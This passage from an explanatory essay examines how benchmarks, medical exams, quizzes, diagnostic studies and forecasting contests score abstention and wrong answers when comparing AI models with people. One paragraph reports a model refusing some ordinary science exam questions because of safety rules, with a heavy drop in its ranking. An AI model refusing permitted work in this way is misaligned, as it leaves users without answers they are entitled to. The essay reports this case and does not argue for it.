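The same table also ranks the four models without the check. Gemini 3 Pro is first in every column, whatever the penalty or instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on accuracy, second when an analyst applies a penalty of 1 that the models weren't told about, and last again when they are told. Without any prompting, it left about a third of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4. When the question stated the penalty, GPT-5 and Grok 4 became more cautious too, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost its advantage. The gaps between these three are small at a penalty of 1, and Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings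 and did not intend a controlled comparison between them. Still, the results show that rescoring existing answers can give a different ranking from announcing the penalty in advance.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rule. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Although the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, according to Kalai and colleagues, they didn't abstain enough to avoid these negative scores.

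Open-rubric tests state a penalty for errors, but users rarely do. Someone who asks a chatbot about Santa Anna doesn't add that a wrong date would be three times as bad as a right one would be good. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such questions could also test whether a model can judge for itself how much harm an error would do, if evaluators could agree on the harm. The open-rubric results therefore show how far models can adjust their caution on request. The first run, in which GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and o4-mini declined 3%, is a better guide to the caution a user would meet in an ordinary chat.

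### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, runs a larger test with a fixed penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system drafts the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This instruction gives the direction of the incentive but is less exact than an open rubric with a stated threshold.

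A grading model then sorts the answers into four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it can't be certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers in these categories, the headline score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

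which is the usual error penalty with $L = 1$, multiplied by 100. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", $i/(p + i + a)$. This is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, and not among all the answers it gave. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a hallucination rate of 90%.

At the launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score after the penalty, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% implies that it got about 49% of all questions wrong, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right but about 22% wrong, so it scored about −6 and finished above GPT-5 with less than half as many right answers. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.8 per wrong answer, and at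 0.5 GPT-5 would have stayed well ahead.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026. The table shows the leading models on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* around the start of November 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 joined the ranking. The words in brackets are settings for how much computation a model uses for each answer.

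| Place | By accuracy | By penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1's two figures imply that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. The two models swap places in the ranking when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.5. A user who can easily spot and discard wrong answers might reasonably choose Claude Fable 5.1, but one who would act on an answer without checking it should choose Gemini 4 Carbon.

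The two rankings have disagreed at some times and agreed at others. In about April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57%, but third after the penalty, with a score of 20 against 33 for the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By about August, the top three were the same and in the same order on both measures, with Claude Fable 5 first. About a month later, Claude Fable 5.1 was first on accuracy and GPT-6 Astra was first after the penalty, but its lead of 44 to 43 was too small to mean much.

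Artificial Analysis also combines results from nine tests into an overall index, which developers are more likely to notice than the individual results. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the index. Accuracy is worth 10 of those 15 points and avoiding hallucinations is worth the other 5, so a model that declined to answer every question would still get those 5.

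### When declining is right, and when it isn't

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only questions with known answers, so a model that abstains normally deprives the user of an answer that exists. Other questions have no good answer. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, covers several reasons to withhold an answer, including missing information and false premises, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. For example, a question about the year in which Santa Anna won a Nobel Prize falsely assumes that he won one. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar case from a test of social bias, which describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The correct option is that there is no way to know. On questions like these, plain accuracy already rewards abstention without a penalty for wrong answers.

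A test made up only of unanswerable questions would give full marks to a model that declined everything, so evaluators need to include answerable questions too. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports results for the two kinds separately. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but it also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3.5-9B had the best overall result, declining 92% of the questions it should have declined and about 6% of those it should have answered. On the unanswerable questions alone, Qwen3-8B would look like the best of the three.

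AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate has the same weakness when reported alone. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model far from the top in accuracy, had the lowest rate in the August and September 2026 rankings, at 1%. A very low rate doesn't distinguish a model that judges its own knowledge well from one that declines almost every question.

Models also decline to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 refused some science questions because of safety rules about dangerous subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which the model ranked second on a graduate-level science exam, with 93% accuracy, when an older model answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 56% and ranked 94th. An analyst who treated those refusals as "I don't know" would conclude that the model was unsure of a lot of science, even though the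 refusals are not evidence about its confidence.

Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained also ignores hedges. "I would guess 1837" and "It was definitely 1837" get the same mark, although the first gives the reader a reason to check. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like later tests to handle such wording. AA-Omniscience has a fourth category, "partially correct", but it covers missing detail, not expressed doubt. A model that hedges every uncertain answer could therefore get the same penalised score as one that presents its guesses as certain.

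### Do models abstain when their confidence is low?

An abstention is a useful middle answer only if it depends on how likely the model is to be right. A model could instead have learned to decline certain topics or styles of question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in four stages on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and used 1,000 of them for the main experiments.

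In the first stage, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, after adjusting the probabilities on another 1,000 questions so that they better matched how often answers were right. They also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second stage, the same questions came with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The researchers could then see whether confidence under forced choice predicted who would later abstain, using the model

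$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{Conf} + \beta_D\,\text{Diff})$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, Conf is the first-stage confidence, and Diff measures the question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, which gives an implied confidence threshold of

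$$-\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D\,\text{Diff}}{\beta_C}$$

For example, if $\beta_0 = 4$, $\beta_C = -10$ and difficulty has no effect, the threshold is 0.4. A model with those values would abstain 88% of the time at a confidence of 0.2 and 12% of the time at 0.6. The more negative $\beta_C$ is, the more sharply the model switches from abstaining to answering.

Confidence had about ten times the effect of the alternatives the researchers tested, such as the question's topic and wording, or how easily a search would find relevant facts. This is only a correlation, so in the third stage they changed Gemma's internal activity directly. They took 25 questions on which it strongly favored an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it did so weakly, averaged its activity on each set, and used the difference between the two averages as a "high confidence" direction. Adding activity in that direction made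 Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Most of the change came from probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, rather than from a change in how Gemma turned probabilities into a decision.

In the fourth stage, the models were instructed to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. How often they abstained changed with the threshold.

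The instructions in the second stage warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Some abstentions may therefore have meant "none of these is right" rather than "I don't know". The experiment also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the findings describe only models that already abstained more often.

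This result need not conflict with the negative scores that Kalai and colleagues found at high penalties, because the two experiments measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues compare abstentions with the model's own confidence, while a penalised score depends on whether the model's answers are correct. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time can follow a threshold of 0.75 perfectly and still lose points overall on the questions it answers. Kumaran and colleagues also spelled out the steps in their instructions, while a question that offers 75% credit for abstaining leaves the model to work out when to abstain.

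Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence helped to predict when it abstained, even after they accounted for the probability of its answer. Stated confidence did so despite being worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. So an evaluator can't fully reconstruct a model's abstentions by applying a cut-off to the probabilities from a forced-choice test, and has to give the model the option to abstain to find out when it would.

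*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested two ways to improve one model's decisions about when to answer, using Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Training the model itself, with rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, gave no consistent gain. Training a separate selector, which uses the question and the proposed answer to decide whether to show that answer, worked better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the selector raised the share of questions answered on a trivia set from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is about 11 more right answers per hundred questions with no more wrong ones, so the selector scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. On a second set of questions, which the selector had not trained on, it beat the filter but still scored worse than abstaining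 every time.

### What the best-known benchmarks reward

These tests are a small part of how developers judge models. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its scoring guide, an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains made-up facts could get 5 or 6.

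One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration as well as accuracy. It has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic fields, and models state their confidence in each answer. Most models in the original results had a calibration error above 70%, roughly what a model would get if it were 90% confident in every answer and right less than 20% of the time. Kalai and colleagues object to using this figure as a measure of false answers. A model that got every question wrong with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, although a reader who ignored the stated confidence would still end up with wrong answers. A model that got every question right with 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

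Accuracy on the exam has risen since that review, when every reported score was below 30%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a revised set of 1,000 questions. The model scored 58% on the half that tests knowledge, so what it should do when it doesn't know an answer still matters. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing existing tests instead of adding new ones, and Artificial Analysis has done something close to this. Its Decision Index includes the exam's multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

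No humans answered the questions in the SimpleQA experiments, AA-Omniscience, AbstentionBench, *Know2Guess* or the confidence experiments, so these tests rank only models. But among the ten benchmarks, GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, has human scores. Artificial Analysis reports 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from other fields who could search the web. These scores include guesses because GPQA has no "I don't know" option. If each person either knew the answer or guessed at random, the experts would have known about 53% of the answers and the people from other fields about 12%.

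## Are people and models given the same chance to decline?

Medical schools in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom use progress tests, which let students answer "I don't know". The Dutch version has 200 questions set at the level of a graduating doctor, and roughly 10,000 students take it together four times a year. Beginners know few of the answers, so they can choose a question mark, which scores zero. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* gives the penalty for a wrong answer as $1/(n-1)$ points on a question with $n$ options, which is a full point with two options and a quarter of a point with five.

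Under that penalty, a student who can rule out even one option should answer. But *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* notes that more risk-averse students tend to choose the question mark even when they have partial knowledge.

Suppose two students with the same knowledge know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and can narrow each of the other 40 down to two options. The bolder student guesses on all 40, gets about 20 right, and scores $60 + 20 - 20/3 \approx 73$. The cautious student chooses the question mark for all 40 and scores 60. Under forced choice, both would expect to get 80 right.

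The organisers of the Dutch progress test looked for partial knowledge by asking students who didn't know an answer to mark the option they thought most likely. *The progress test of medicine* reports that offering a question mark, meaning "don't know", lowered the share of correct answers, which suggests that students can use partial knowledge when they have to answer.

This matters when a model that always answers sits the same test. *ChatGPT in medical school* reported in 2023 that ChatGPT got two-thirds of a German progress test right, ahead of almost all students in years 1 to 3 and about level with those from year 4 onwards. If the students could choose a question mark instead of answering, their count of right answers understates what they would have scored by guessing too. This makes the near-tie with students from year 4 onwards less certain, but the lead over beginners was probably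 too large for guessing to matter. On a 100-question, five-option test, a student with 30 right answers and 50 blanks would gain only about 10 by guessing blindly.

### Exams with negative marking

In *When AI models take the exam* (2025), Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues let both students and models leave questions blank, with the same penalties for wrong answers. Early in 2025, they gave five models the final exams of four clinical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain and compared the results with 442 student scores. The prompt included the penalty, the instruction "If unsure, omit answer", and a request to maximise the score. The models still answered every question. They averaged 8.75 out of 10, and the students averaged 5.76.

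Answering everything was the best policy. The penalty was 0.33 in two courses and 0.25 in the other two, so under Chow's rule it was worth answering when confidence exceeded about 0.25 or 0.20, respectively. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.25. The advice to omit uncertain answers therefore conflicted with the instruction to maximise the score. The prompts in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) contain a similar conflict, because they invite a model to abstain if it is not confident but set the penalty at $1/(N-1)$ for $N$ options. A model that answers every question on such a test may be responding correctly to the penalty, or it may answer whatever the penalty is.

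Blank answers can't explain the models' lead, though they may have lowered the students' scores. A student who scores 5.78 out of 10 must have got at least 57.8% of the answers right, and so left at most 42.2% blank. The table uses the largest possible number of blanks in each course and counts half of them as right, as if the students had answered them.

| Course | Students' mean | Students' mean if they had filled every blank | Lowest-scoring model |
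|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Neurology | 7.3 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Respiratory medicine | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Cardiovascular medicine | 5.3 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Even under these generous assumptions, every model beats the average student in every course, though a much larger penalty could still change the ranking. Unlike the students, the models had no time limit, and two of them skipped the cardiovascular questions that contained images.

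### The Indian engineering entrance exam

JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, gives 3 marks for a right answer on single-answer questions and takes away 1 for a wrong one. Questions with several right options give 4 marks for choosing all of them, fewer for choosing only some, and −2 for including any wrong option.

Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, tested whether GPT-4 could use these rules. On multiple-choice questions worth 1,074 marks, it scored 308 when the prompt didn't mention the marking scheme and 198 when the prompt stated the scheme and allowed skipping. Marks for right answers fell from 489 to 404, and marks lost to wrong answers rose from 181 to 206. Skipping a question can't increase the penalties, so the new prompt must also have made some of GPT-4's answers worse.

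They then used software to determine what to skip. GPT-4 answered each question eight times, and the software kept an option only if it appeared in a large enough share of the replies. The researchers chose the cut-offs using exams from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on those from 2022 and 2023. A vote over the eight replies raised the total from 66 to 69, and the cut-offs raised it to 72.

The best cut-off for single-answer questions was one reply in eight, so the software answered whenever it had an answer to give. This fits the marking scheme, under which answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 25%. For questions with several right options, the best cut-off was 75%. If a candidate is sure of one option on a question with at least three right ones, adding another gains 1 mark if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so the break-even chance is also 75%.

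To compare GPT-4 with students, Arora and colleagues scaled its 49 marks out of 229 on the text-only questions of the 2023 exam to 77 out of 360. A candidate needed about 70 marks to be in the top 20% and about 97 to be in the top 10%. If the cut-offs raised GPT-4's score by 4%, as they did on the two test years together, it would have had about 74 marks without them, still in the top 20% but not the top 10%.

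*mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) applied a similar method to the 2025 exam, with ten replies per question. Its prompts didn't state the marking scheme. The human marks come from students who could choose what to skip, so the paper compares them with the models' scores after skipping. The table shows some of the scores, which are out of 360.

| Candidate | Every question answered | With skipping |
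|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | −22 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 259 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 254 | 285 |
| GPT-5 | 291 | 295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 300 |
| Human qualifying mark | | 74 |
| Ten best students | | 324 |
| Best student | | 332 |

Skipping lifts Gemma 3 27B from below the qualifying mark for students to above it. It also moves Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly ahead of GPT-5-mini. None of the models scores as high as the best students. Part of each gain may come from voting over ten replies rather than from skipping, as half of GPT-4's gain did in 2023. Students also get one attempt at each paper and three hours to finish it, and the models had no such limit.

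Other details of the test can matter more than the chance to skip. ByteDance's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) describes a separate run of the 2025 exam, with deductions for wrong answers and five samples per question. Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 336.2 out of 360 in that run, which would have beaten the best student. Without skipping, the same model scored 82 marks lower in Mukherjee and Ghosh's test, where skipping added only 31. Strict marking may explain some of the difference. For example, Mukherjee and Ghosh marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer of 0.162 wrong on an earlier exam paper because the answer key listed 0.16. A model that scores 336 also has few wrong answers left to avoid, so the option to skip can hardly affect its rank.

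### A quiz in which players choose when to answer

Exams record one decision per question, whether to answer. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) uses a quiz that shows how confidence changes as evidence builds up. A moderator reads clues to a single answer, from hardest to easiest, and either team can interrupt by buzzing. A right answer earns 10 points and an early wrong one loses 5, so players have to weigh the risk of an error against the risk that the other team answers first.

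Seventeen teams of experienced players and three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct, played 93 matches on 243 questions. The models can't listen and interrupt, so the researchers worked out in advance what each would answer after every clue and how confident it would be. A model "buzzed" when the probability it gave its answer passed a fixed threshold.

At the peak, the strongest quarter of the human teams made more than twice as many correct buzzes per match as the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also buzzed wrongly more often than the human teams. Part of the gap arose because the top models were worse at choosing when to buzz. When players and models had to guess after every clue, those models were right more often than most of the human players for most of each question.

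Sung and colleagues tested this more closely by asking fifteen players to guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. On most questions, people would buzz more than half the time when their guess was right, while the models would buzz less than 45% of the time. People were also usually less likely than the models to buzz when their guess was wrong. Too much caution can't explain both differences, because a lower threshold would make the models buzz more often on wrong guesses as well as right ones. The models' confidence was therefore a poorer guide than people's to which guesses were right.

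However, the questions favoured the humans. Writers could see the guesses and confidence of an older model, GPT-3.5, and the researchers encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. Such questions are likely to mislead related models too, so the results probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence on ordinary questions. The researchers also set the buzzing thresholds using human games on older, easier questions. In every subject category, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players, while GPT-4 had a worse one. These models are now old, so the quiz is better evidence about how to make the comparison than about current systems.

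### Skill and caution in diagnosis

A doctor's answer when reading a scan, like a quiz player's, depends on how well they can tell the cases apart and how much evidence they want before answering. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each case gives the doctor an amount of evidence $x$, which tends to be higher when the patient has the disease. In the simplest version, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy patients and on $d'$ for sick ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The doctor calls a case positive when $x$ is above a personal cut-off $c$. A larger $d'$ means the doctor is better at telling the cases apart, and a lower $c$ means the doctor needs less evidence to say "disease".

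Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients the reader calls negative. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \Phi(-c)$$

Lowering the cut-off $c$ raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second for every possible $c$. A reader who says only yes or no supplies one point on that curve, called an operating point. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises skill across all cut-offs, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

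Suppose reader A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.40, while reader B has 0.60 and 0.05. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 are sick, A would find nine or ten of them and raise about 396 false alarms. B would find six and raise about 50. Solving the equations gives $d' = 1.90$ for both, so they are equally skilled, and their results differ only because they use different cut-offs.

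| | Cut-off $c$ | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Reader B | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average of A and B | | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| Their shared curve at the average false-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.225 |

The average falls below the shared curve because it lies on the straight line between the two readers, and the curve runs above that line. A model with the same skill, set to a false-positive rate of 0.225, would have a sensitivity of 0.87 and look about ten percentage points better than the "average doctor".

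The average describes what happens to a patient sent at random to A or B, who has a 77.5% chance of a correct diagnosis if sick and a 22.5% chance of a false alarm if healthy. A hospital would therefore benefit from replacing the pair with the model, but it could benefit just as much by getting the two readers to agree on a cut-off.

### Reader averages in published studies

In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) argue that this mistake is common, citing a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI averaged the human participants' sensitivity, specificity or related measures. They propose using a method from meta-analysis, where researchers have long combined diagnostic test studies that used different cut-offs. The analyst treats each doctor as a separate study, counts that doctor's true and false positives and negatives, and fits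 a summary ROC curve to the whole group. This method accounts for the link between sensitivity and specificity, and its margin of error reflects the number of both doctors and cases.

The method reverses the apparent result of a well-known skin cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, which compared a model with 22 dermatologists deciding whether each lesion needed a biopsy. The average dermatologist's point fell below the model's ROC curve, which made the model look better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found that only four of the 22 were worse than this average point. The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the model.

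The reversal is not conclusive. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the dermatologists' results by eye from a published figure, and the original study gave no confidence interval for the model. A curve fitted to yes-or-no decisions also has to extend to cut-offs that few of the doctors used. But the model's apparent lead over the average dermatologist clearly came partly from the averaging.

Other comparisons changed less. In a study of knee scans, neither the original researchers nor the new analysis found a significant difference between a model and the doctors, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.953. For CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, the radiologists' average was already close to the summary curve. The model's AUC was still higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.73, but the radiologists' interval was wide, from 0.66 to 0.83, because the study had only four radiologists and about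 60 cases of pneumonia. The original researchers had called the model's lead significant, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer conclude that the evidence for it is not compelling.

An analyst could avoid the problem by asking each doctor to rate their confidence on a scale of at least five levels, drawing a curve for each doctor, and averaging the curves. This preserves the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer discards. It suits mammography, where doctors already use graded scores. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object to using it for other tasks, because radiologists normally report a lung nodule as present or absent and may behave differently when asked to rate it out of 100 in an experiment.

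### Scans that give no clear answer

Sometimes the right reading of a scan is that it shows too little to decide. Many studies drop these cases or count them as positive or negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends keeping them in a table with three rows for the test result and two columns for the patient's true condition, following a meta-analysis by Schuetz and colleagues from 2012. An invented example with 200 patients shows what depends on this choice:

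| Test result | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 12 | 15 |
| Negative | 8 | 80 |

The same 200 results support four different reports:

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 91% | 94% |
| Counted as positive | 92% | 80% |
| Counted as negative | 80% | 95% |
| Counted as wrong in both columns | 80% | 80% |

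The last row uses the "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient is sick and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. A model that always answered and scored 86% on both measures would look worse than this test if the analyst dropped the inconclusive results, but better if the analyst counted them as wrong.

Schuetz and colleagues collected 26 studies of CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries that calcium deposits can make unreadable. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed those studies and found shifts like those in the example. One way of counting the unreadable scans lowered specificity, and another lowered sensitivity. The paper's statistical model gave results close to those from dropping the unreadable scans.

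The stricter count does not always change which test performs better. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* counted non-diagnostic scans against CT angiography. This lowered the test's sensitivity and specificity, but it still outperformed a nuclear heart scan and an exercise ECG.

Intention-to-diagnose analysis keeps a test from looking better by avoiding hard cases, but it counts a request for another scan as a wrong diagnosis. That may be too harsh when a second scan is cheap and safe. It would also be unfair to apply this rule only to the doctors in a comparison where the model could not return "inconclusive".

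### Passing difficult cases to a clinician

A model can also give a middle answer by deferring the case to a clinician. Some systems only rule out disease by clearing patients who are very unlikely to have it, and others only rule it in by flagging those who very probably do. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) extends ROC analysis to such systems and applies it to mammography.

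The model from the earlier example, with $d' = 1.90$, shows why these systems need care. Suppose it uses two cut-offs. It clears patients scoring below −0.43, who make up 33% of the healthy and 1% of the sick. It flags those scoring above 2.33, who make up 33% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. It defers everyone in between, about 66% of each group.

If an analyst scored the model only on the cases it decided, its sensitivity and specificity would both be 97%. The model would look far better than readers A and B, whose skill is identical, because it left two-thirds of the cases to someone else. A fair comparison would test the doctors on the same third of the cases, or compare the doctors working alone with the doctors and model working together.

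The combined result depends on who reads the deferred cases. If the readers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, given the patient's true condition, each reader has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on the deferred cases as on all cases.

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Model, then reader A | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Reader B alone | 0.60 | 0.05 |
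| Model, then reader B | 0.73 | 0.04 |

Both readers do better with the model, A by raising fewer false alarms and B by missing fewer sick patients. In practice, scans that are hard for a model may also be hard for doctors, which would shrink these gains. An evaluation therefore needs the doctors' actual readings of the deferred cases.

### When forcing an answer is the better measurement

Forced choice can remove the differences in caution that complicate these comparisons. Suppose readers A and B each see pairs of scans, one from a sick patient and one from a healthy patient, and must say which patient is sick. Each picks the scan with more evidence of disease, so the personal cut-off no longer matters. The difference in evidence between the two scans is centred on $d'$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives

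$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.34) = 0.91$$

for both readers. This is also the area under their ROC curve. The forced pairs show that A and B are equally skilled, while their ordinary yes-or-no readings made them look very different. An equally skilled model would score 91% too, and nobody would have to choose a cut-off for it.

Forced choice does the same for the two students at the start, who both expect 80 right answers once neither can leave a blank. This is a good reason to use it when comparing how much people and models know. On an ordinary exam, whether a student leaves a blank depends on both knowledge and temperament, and an analyst can't separate the two afterwards.

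Blind guessing adds random error to test scores, typically about 3 marks either way on 40 four-option questions. *The progress test of medicine* reports that studies disagree on whether penalties for wrong answers and a question mark ("don't know") option make scores more or less reliable.

Forced choice also can't show whether someone recognises when not to answer. A clinic that plans to let a model clear scans on its own needs to know how many scans the model will leave for a person to read and how often it will wrongly clear a sick patient, but the paired test measures neither. The Dutch organisers kept the question mark option for a similar reason. They want future doctors to learn that they cannot know everything, and they accept that the option may disadvantage students who are less inclined to guess.

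## Does the choice of score change whether AI matches human forecasters?

Forecasting contests ask people and models for probabilities, so neither has to commit to a definite answer. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, the organisers wait until June and score the 70% against the outcome. They can still discard information when they choose how to score the forecasts and when they announce who won.

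### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and values closer to zero are better. The 0.7 forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

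Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the reported probability $p$, and the second is zero only when $p = q$. The expected logarithmic score, $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, peaks at $p = q$, the only point where its slope, $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero.

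Expected accuracy at a 0.5 cut-off does not peak at the forecaster's true belief. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening expects to be right 70% of the time whether they report 0.51, 0.70 or 0.99, because all three count as "yes". An honest report is therefore not the only one that earns the best expected score, so accuracy is not strictly proper. A score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. Under that score, the same forecaster expects 0.58 points for reporting 0.70 and 0.70 points for reporting 1.

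Suppose seven of ten events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a probability of 0.9. Forecaster B gives 0.7 to six of the events that happen, 0.45 to the seventh, and 0.55 to the three that don't. The last column is for a forecaster who knows only that about seven in ten such events happen.

| | A | B | 0.7 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.21 |
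| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.76 | −0.53 | −0.61 |

A beats B on accuracy but does worse on both proper scores. A's Brier score is no better than that of a constant 50% forecast, because each of A's three confident misses has a squared error of 0.81. B's four wrong forecasts are all within 0.05 of the 0.5 cut-off. Moving each by 0.1, to the other side of the cut-off, would raise B's accuracy from 60% to 100% but improve the Brier score only from 0.175 to 0.135.

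Accuracy is the right score for a user who must act on every forecast and loses equally from both kinds of mistake. That user should prefer A. Other users need other cut-offs. Suppose a user acts when the forecast reaches $t$, and pays $2t$ for a false alarm and $2(1-t)$ for a missed event, which are costs that make $t$ the best cut-off. Averaged over every $t$ from 0 to 1, the cost of a forecast $p$ is

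$$\int_p^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \int_0^p 2t\,dt = p^2$$

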